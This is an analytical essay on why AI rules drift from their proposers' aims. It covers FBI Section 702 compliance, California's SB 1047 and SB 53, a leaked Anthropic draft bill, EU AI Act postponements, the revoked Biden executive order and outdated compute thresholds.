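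The pressure to use such weapons is greatest in wartime, when an official could also most easily claim an urgent need. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive and, until the end of 2029, to report each year on approvals and waivers for these weapons. The public still does not know how many weapons have gone through the review or how many failed it. Other governments would have to take the Pentagon's word that it follows its directive, and the Pentagon could rewrite the directive without asking them.

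### FBI searches for Americans

Outsiders know much more about how the FBI has used a large surveillance database, because a court supervises it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets American agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a warrant for each person. These include messages exchanged with Americans. An FBI agent may search the collection for an American's name or email address only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Each year the government must ask a special court, which mostly works in secret, to approve its procedures.

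In October 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's procedures were inadequate. Over a few days in March 2017, against its lawyers' advice, the bureau had searched for more than 70,000 phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers linked to people with access to its buildings and computers. Congress had also told the bureau to keep a record of every search for an American. The FBI logged its searches without marking which concerned Americans, and argued that sorting them would take too much of its agents' time. The court rejected that argument, a higher court upheld the ruling in 2019, and the FBI then changed its systems.

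The improper searches continued. The court called the violations persistent and widespread in an April 2022 opinion, which the government released a year later. Agents had looked up 133 people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, and an analyst more than 19,000 donors to a candidate for Congress. News organisations counted more than 278,000 improper searches in the opinion.

Until June 2021, the FBI's computers automatically included the Section 702 collection in ordinary searches, so agents sometimes searched it without meaning to. The bureau then made agents choose to include it. It also began to require a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches, and a written reason before an agent read the results of a search for an American.

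| Twelve months to the end of November | Search terms concerning Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | About 850,000 |
| 2021 | About 3 million |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |

The 2021 figure is unusually high because more than half of that year's searches came from one investigation into foreign hackers. But searches in 2022 were also 86% below the 2020 level. Much of that decline probably came from the new computer setting, which required little self-restraint from agents. The FBI's internal auditors found that the share of searches meeting the legal standard rose from 82% before the reforms to 96% after. If 4% of the searches in the 2022 row were improper, that would still be about 4,800 in a year, though far fewer than before.

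When Congress renewed the law in April 2024, it required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American, except in emergencies. It also banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. Later that year, Justice Department officials discovered that agents had been using a filter to pick out particular people's messages, and that the system didn't record this as a search. The figure of 5,518 is therefore too low by an unknown amount. In October 2025 the department's inspector general concluded that widespread improper searching had stopped, but warned about the unrecorded use of the filter.

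The FBI, a powerful security agency, changed its behaviour in this case, though only after several years of adverse rulings. It risked losing a tool it valued highly, because the court could have refused to approve the programme and Congress could have let it expire. No agency is publicly known to have lost anything comparable for leaving its AI inventory blank.

### Refusal, incapacity and missing records

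The FBI came close to refusing to mark which of its searches were for Americans. It understood what the court wanted and was able to do it, but argued that it should not have to. A binding order changed its position, which more money or training would not have done.

Other agencies lack the means to comply. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 2% of new American PhDs in machine learning went to work for the government in 2020. They think a lack of expert staff and committed leaders explains most of the failures they found, though they don't rule out other causes. The problem may be growing as agencies use more AI with fewer people, according to a technology official at the Department of Agriculture whose view Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. A rule that a person must check each output is of little use if the agency has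 dismissed the people who would do it.

Lack of staff is a less convincing excuse for some agencies than for others. In the month that Homeland Security's new directive took effect, its agency ICE signed a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people. If the department could spend that much on surveillance, it could probably have afforded to finish its inventory on time. It may have considered the inventory unimportant, which falls somewhere between refusing to comply and being unable to. This is likely to be common where nobody imposes a penalty.

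The Small Business Administration published its first AI inventory in March 2026, years after the government began requiring them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that agency officials could not say why there had been none before, because the responsible staff had left and there was too little documentation. The agency had paused nearly all its use of AI in March 2025 to check that it complied with new orders, so it was willing to follow at least some rules.

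Auditors may have fewer records to check in future. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. An official's exchange with a chatbot becomes one if, for example, the agency relies on it for a decision, and even then the agency may be able to destroy it once it is no longer needed. This is sensible for a request to tidy up an email, but without the exchange, an auditor may be unable to tell whether an official checked the AI's answer or just copied it.

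## Why do AI laws end up different from what their proposers wanted?

People other than its proposers usually alter an AI rule before any agency or company has to follow it. Legislators bargain away its strictest duties, officials postpone it, or a new government repeals it. The companies it regulates help write it, and engineers find cheaper ways to build the systems it was meant to cover. All of this has happened to prominent AI laws and bills since 2023, and a limit on AI research would face the same pressures.

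### California's two bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, introduced *SB 1047*, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Under the bill, a developer could not release a model, or use it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause critical harm, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

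The bargaining began well before the bill reached the governor. According to Maria Bustamante, Wiener removed a planned state regulator and the threat of perjury charges in August, after advice from the industry. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Some changes made the bill stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* proposed outside audits from 2028, and the final text moved the start to 2026.

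Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then appointed a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* found that the group's recommendations mostly matched the policies he had vetoed, but did not seriously discuss legal liability. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the group's report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

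The table compares the vetoed bill with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Before training | Written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down | Nothing |
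| Release | Forbidden at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a public report on the model |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Companies renting out computing clusters | Must check large customers | Nothing |
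| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, but only staff who work on safety risks |
| Risks from use inside the company | Same "unreasonable risk" test as release | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months |

Under SB 1047, a company that spent $500 million on the computing for one model could have owed $50 million for a first serious violation and $150 million for a later one. Under SB 53, the new law, it would owe at most $1 million per violation. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish but sets no standard for its contents, so a company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

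Legislators also cut parts of SB 53 before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the late cuts, which included audits from 2030 and a maximum fine of $10 million. Legislators also removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covered. Developers would have had to report any theft of a model's core code that could create a safety risk, but San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reported that a change on 5 September limited this to thefts that lead to someone being hurt or killed. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy an American company's best model, and the company would not have to tell California unless someone was hurt or killed as a result.

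Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 does not explain how it differs from SB 53, the bill he signed. He had criticised SB 1047 for using a test based on computing power and cost, but SB 53 has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test, so it also leaves out small, specialised models. He had also complained that SB 1047 applied "stringent standards" to even basic uses of a large model, and SB 53 dropped most of those standards.

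### A bill written by an AI company

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms. The federal government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need to persuade a federal court.

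The figures of 50 people and $1 billion also appear in SB 53, where they define the risks that a company must plan for and describe. Anthropic's draft made them much more restrictive by using them as the minimum harm that would justify stopping a model.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Both would make developers hire outside evaluators, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, pointed out that Anthropic's version had no licensing or standards for them. A developer could therefore choose the least demanding evaluator. The draft also told the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block one. Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53, and Anthropic's would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model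 over catastrophic risks. Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to rewrite the draft bill's wording on state laws, which he called "not precise enough". In a reply quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino said that lawmakers had wanted to see the company's published ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wants passed. In December Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, conceded that the section on state laws was too broad and said that federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states could exceed, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He also promised to support compulsory audits and waiting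 periods to slow AI systems that improve their successors.

Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the Trump administration had singled it out. There is a reasonable argument for requiring a court order, because a government that can block any model on its own authority can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. But in an emergency, the model might do its damage while the case is still in court.

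### Who gains from a rule?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. His examples included licensing boards that keep newcomers out of a profession. Industries can do this when the costs are spread across many people. If a rule costs ten million people a dollar each and earns five companies $2 million each, the companies will hire lobbyists and hardly anyone else will notice. Political scientists call the result capture.

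SB 53 fits the mechanism better than it fits Stigler's conclusion. Legislators cut the audits and large fines, whose cost would have fallen on a few companies while the benefit, a lower chance of a disaster, was spread over everyone. But most of the industry had not asked for a law. Two trade groups opposed even the reduced bill and three more wanted further changes, although some may not have had time to react to the latest cuts. The revenue test also exempts small companies from most duties, whereas an established company trying to keep out competitors would want those duties to apply to them.

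Bruce Yandle, another economist, argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that people with moral aims and people who stand to profit can support the same law. In the American South, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because their legal competitors had to close. Yandle thought that such alliances also shape the details of a rule. In the 1970s, American environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and mining interests in the eastern states wanted to keep selling high-sulphur coal. The resulting rule in effect made new power stations install expensive scrubbers, even where burning cleaner western coal would have cut pollution for less money.

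SB 53 had a coalition of this kind. Its supporters included safety groups, trade unions and Anthropic, which already published a safety framework, so the law mostly required Anthropic's competitors to do what Anthropic was already doing. Anthropic could still have been sincere under Yandle's theory. The leaked bill fits the theory less well. In Yandle's account, the moral party provides public respectability and pays less attention to the fine print. Here, the safety groups were able to read the fine print only because somebody leaked the bill, and within days they attacked the company they had worked with in California.

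The draft shows what one of the companies most favourable to regulation was willing to propose to Congress in private, and that publicity made the company retreat. Because the draft is not law, it can't show that a regulated company got the rules it wanted.

### Europe's postponed duties

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its core provisions would require makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a safety feature in a machine, to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. The Act became law in August 2024 and scheduled most of these duties for 2 August 2026, with another year for AI inside products that already had safety rules.

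Companies needed technical standards to know what the duties meant in practice. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them in 2023, but the bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and a new one that August. In July 2025 dozens of European chief executives asked for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesman said there would be none. Four months later, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) included a delay.

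The Commission wanted the AI Act's high-risk duties to start soon after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with final dates in case they never were. Parliament and the member states kept only the final dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the main group of high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties would have applied. The standards bodies published their first standard that October. If the new dates hold, the Act will be fully in force more than seven years after it was proposed.

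The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system that goes on sale before the new date can stay on sale without meeting the duties unless its design changes significantly. This exemption excludes systems meant for public authorities, but it covers every other design that companies launch during the extra 16 months.

The Omnibus justifies the postponement mainly on the grounds that the standards were late and that member states were slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. Governments' failure to carry out one part of the law became a reason to delay another. The changes also disappointed people who wanted a lighter law. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the Act excessive, called them "more cosmetic than real" and thought that Brussels had mainly bought itself time.

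### How many people have to agree

People could delay the AI Act without opposing its aims. *Implementation* (1973), by Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, describes this kind of failure in a federal plan to create jobs in Oakland, California. In 1966 a government agency promised the city $23 million for public works. Three years later the agency had spent about $3 million and created very few of the jobs, although almost everyone involved supported the plan. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points and 70 separate agreements that the plan required.

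If each agreement is independent and has probability p, the chance of getting all n of them is pⁿ. Ten approvals at 90% each give

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

so a plan that every single participant will probably approve still fails about two times in three. With 70 approvals, even 99% each gives only 49%. If each of the EU's 27 member states had a 90% chance of naming its AI authorities on time, the chance that all of them would do so was about 6%.

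Approvals are rarely independent, though. If nine officials follow the tenth, the chance of getting all ten approvals is 90%. Supporters can also ask again. If each official who refuses gets one more request, again with a 90% chance of success, each approves 99% of the time and all ten approve about 90% of the time. Elinor Bowen made objections of this kind in 1982, adding that supporters can bundle several approvals into one deal and that early agreements create momentum for later ones. Such effects help explain how governments finish projects that need many approvals.

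Dependence can also cause delays. National authorities, testing bodies and companies in Europe were all waiting for the same standards, so a few late committees held them all up.

Reintroducing a rejected proposal also tends to change what gets approved. SB 1047 failed at the last step, and Wiener succeeded a year later by asking for less. As an invented example, suppose that ten people each independently have a 70% chance of accepting a bill, a 25% chance of demanding a cut and a 5% chance of blocking it. Some version of the bill then passes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), but the original text passes less than 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). This model fits California's experience better than one in which people can only accept or reject a bill. An AI treaty would need to satisfy more people than a state bill does, including two-thirds of the US Senate, and treaties from larger forums tend to have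 weaker effects.

### An order that lasted fifteen months

President Biden avoided most of these approvals by issuing an executive order on 30 October 2023, relying on a 1950 law about defence production. The order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and share the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at full speed, had to report them. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a detailed rule requiring quarterly reports.

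The Bureau had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. His party had promised the repeal in its platform the previous summer. The order had lasted less than fifteen months, and the quarterly reports never began.

Some of Biden's policy outlived the order. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute kept testing models under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the White House budget office kept many of the safeguards for agencies' own use of AI. The surviving parts were mostly services and internal procedures, which placed little burden on AI companies. The requirement to report large training runs, the part closest to a limit on research, disappeared from federal policy.

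A statute is harder to repeal, but an AI limit would have to survive for a long time. The United States holds five presidential elections in twenty years. If each had a one-in-five chance of producing a president determined and able to end the limit, it would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Export controls on chips have already been reversed several times in four years, sometimes under the same president.

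### Thresholds that stand still

SB 53 uses the threshold of 10^26 FLOP that Biden chose in 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance every eight months. At that pace, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his order would need only about 4 × 10^24 by December 2026, a twenty-fifth of the Californian threshold and less than half of the European Union's. The estimate comes from older models and may not hold exactly, but DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds, and it matched leading American models on many tests.

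California's law counts the computing a developer uses to refine a model, but not the computing the finished model uses to work through a hard problem.

Legislators knew the threshold would become outdated. SB 53 includes a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the threshold from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only make annual recommendations to the legislature, starting in January 2027, and the legislature must pass another bill to change the threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, and can also designate a smaller model as risky based on its capabilities.

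An old compute threshold still has some use, because the biggest developers train above it and SB 53 was meant for them. But although the threshold was supposed to identify dangerous models, it gradually becomes a way of identifying rich companies.

### When the changes help

Amendments sometimes correct a proposer's mistakes. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules specifically for general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they added a chapter on such models. The Act would be much less relevant to frontier AI if the Commission's text had passed quickly and unchanged. Although the Omnibus introduced delays, it also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse.

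Some amendments also improved SB 1047. Programmers who adapt free models feared that they would become responsible for a system somebody else had built. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to adapt an existing model would have no duties as a developer. This solved a real problem with little loss of safety.

Some of SB 53's supporters considered it better than SB 1047, the vetoed bill that preceded it. Anthropic said it preferred disclosure to SB 1047's technical requirements. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53's restraint. One argument for their view is that nobody yet knows which safety measures work, so a law that fixes them too early may force companies to spend money on the wrong ones. Published frameworks and incident reports should help legislators write the next law. SB 53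 also requires some things that SB 1047 did not, such as a report for each new model and regular summaries of the risks from models a company uses only internally.

Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills. Its director wrote in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the veto gave up the country's "most promising opportunity" for sensible rules. The group supported SB 53 a year later, probably because it preferred a modest law to none, though it may have changed its mind. Passing the modest law has had some benefit, since New York and Illinois have adopted frontier AI laws of their own. Whether a weak law leads to stronger ones or uses up the political will for them probably depends on its other clauses. A federal law that overrode state laws and could not be updated, as Hashim feared of Anthropic's draft, is more likely than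 SB 53 to block later improvements.

### Proposing a limit without controlling it

People who propose limits on AI research mostly work at universities, charities and campaign groups. They can draft a law, but they will not choose the amendments, run the agency that enforces it or decide who gets an exemption. In California, legislators cut outside checks, large fines and the power to stop a release, but kept the publication and reporting requirements. A transparency bill can still do part of its job without the power to stop a release, but a limit on research consists of little besides that kind of power. The same bargaining could therefore produce a law that is called a limit but only requires developers to report training runs.

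A worse outcome is a limit that applies only to some people. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict control of powerful models would concentrate them in the hands of governments and a few companies. Existing laws give this fear some support, since governments seem reluctant to apply AI rules to the uses of AI that give them the most power. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, and a late amendment to SB 53 excluded the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk.

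Only some kinds of limit concentrate power over AI. A cap that applied equally to everyone might spread power more evenly, because the leaders would have to stop while others caught up. A licensing system would tend to concentrate it, because only a few companies could afford the lawyers, inspections and secure buildings, and officials would decide which of those companies to trust. The danger is that bargaining turns a cap into a licensing system. American chip controls moved in that direction when officials went from refusing most sales of certain chips to reviewing each sale.

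Supporters of a limit can answer that AI development is already concentrated in the handful of companies that can afford frontier training, and that an unrestricted race could leave one company or government far ahead of everyone else. If no one could control a superintelligence, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes, whether anyone builds it matters more than who owns it. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely has more reason to worry about who receives exemptions from the limit.

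Whether a law is worth proposing can depend on how harmful its bad versions would be. Suppose having no law is worth 0 and the limit as proposed is worth 100. Proposers expect a 20% chance that it passes intact, a 50% chance that it becomes a reporting duty worth 5, and a 30% chance that it becomes a licence for governments and a few companies. If the licence is worth −40, the proposal has an expected value of 10.5. If the licence is worth −80, the expected value is −1.5, and they would do better not to propose it, even though the chance of success is the same.

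Proposers can try to make unwanted versions of a law less likely by writing the limit to cover government laboratories, letting courts review exemptions, and having the whole law lapse if legislators remove its central rule or fail to renew it. But armies will resist a limit that covers them, court review slows an emergency response, and a law that lapses easily is easier for opponents to end. Legislators can also remove the safeguards, as they did with the audits in SB 53.
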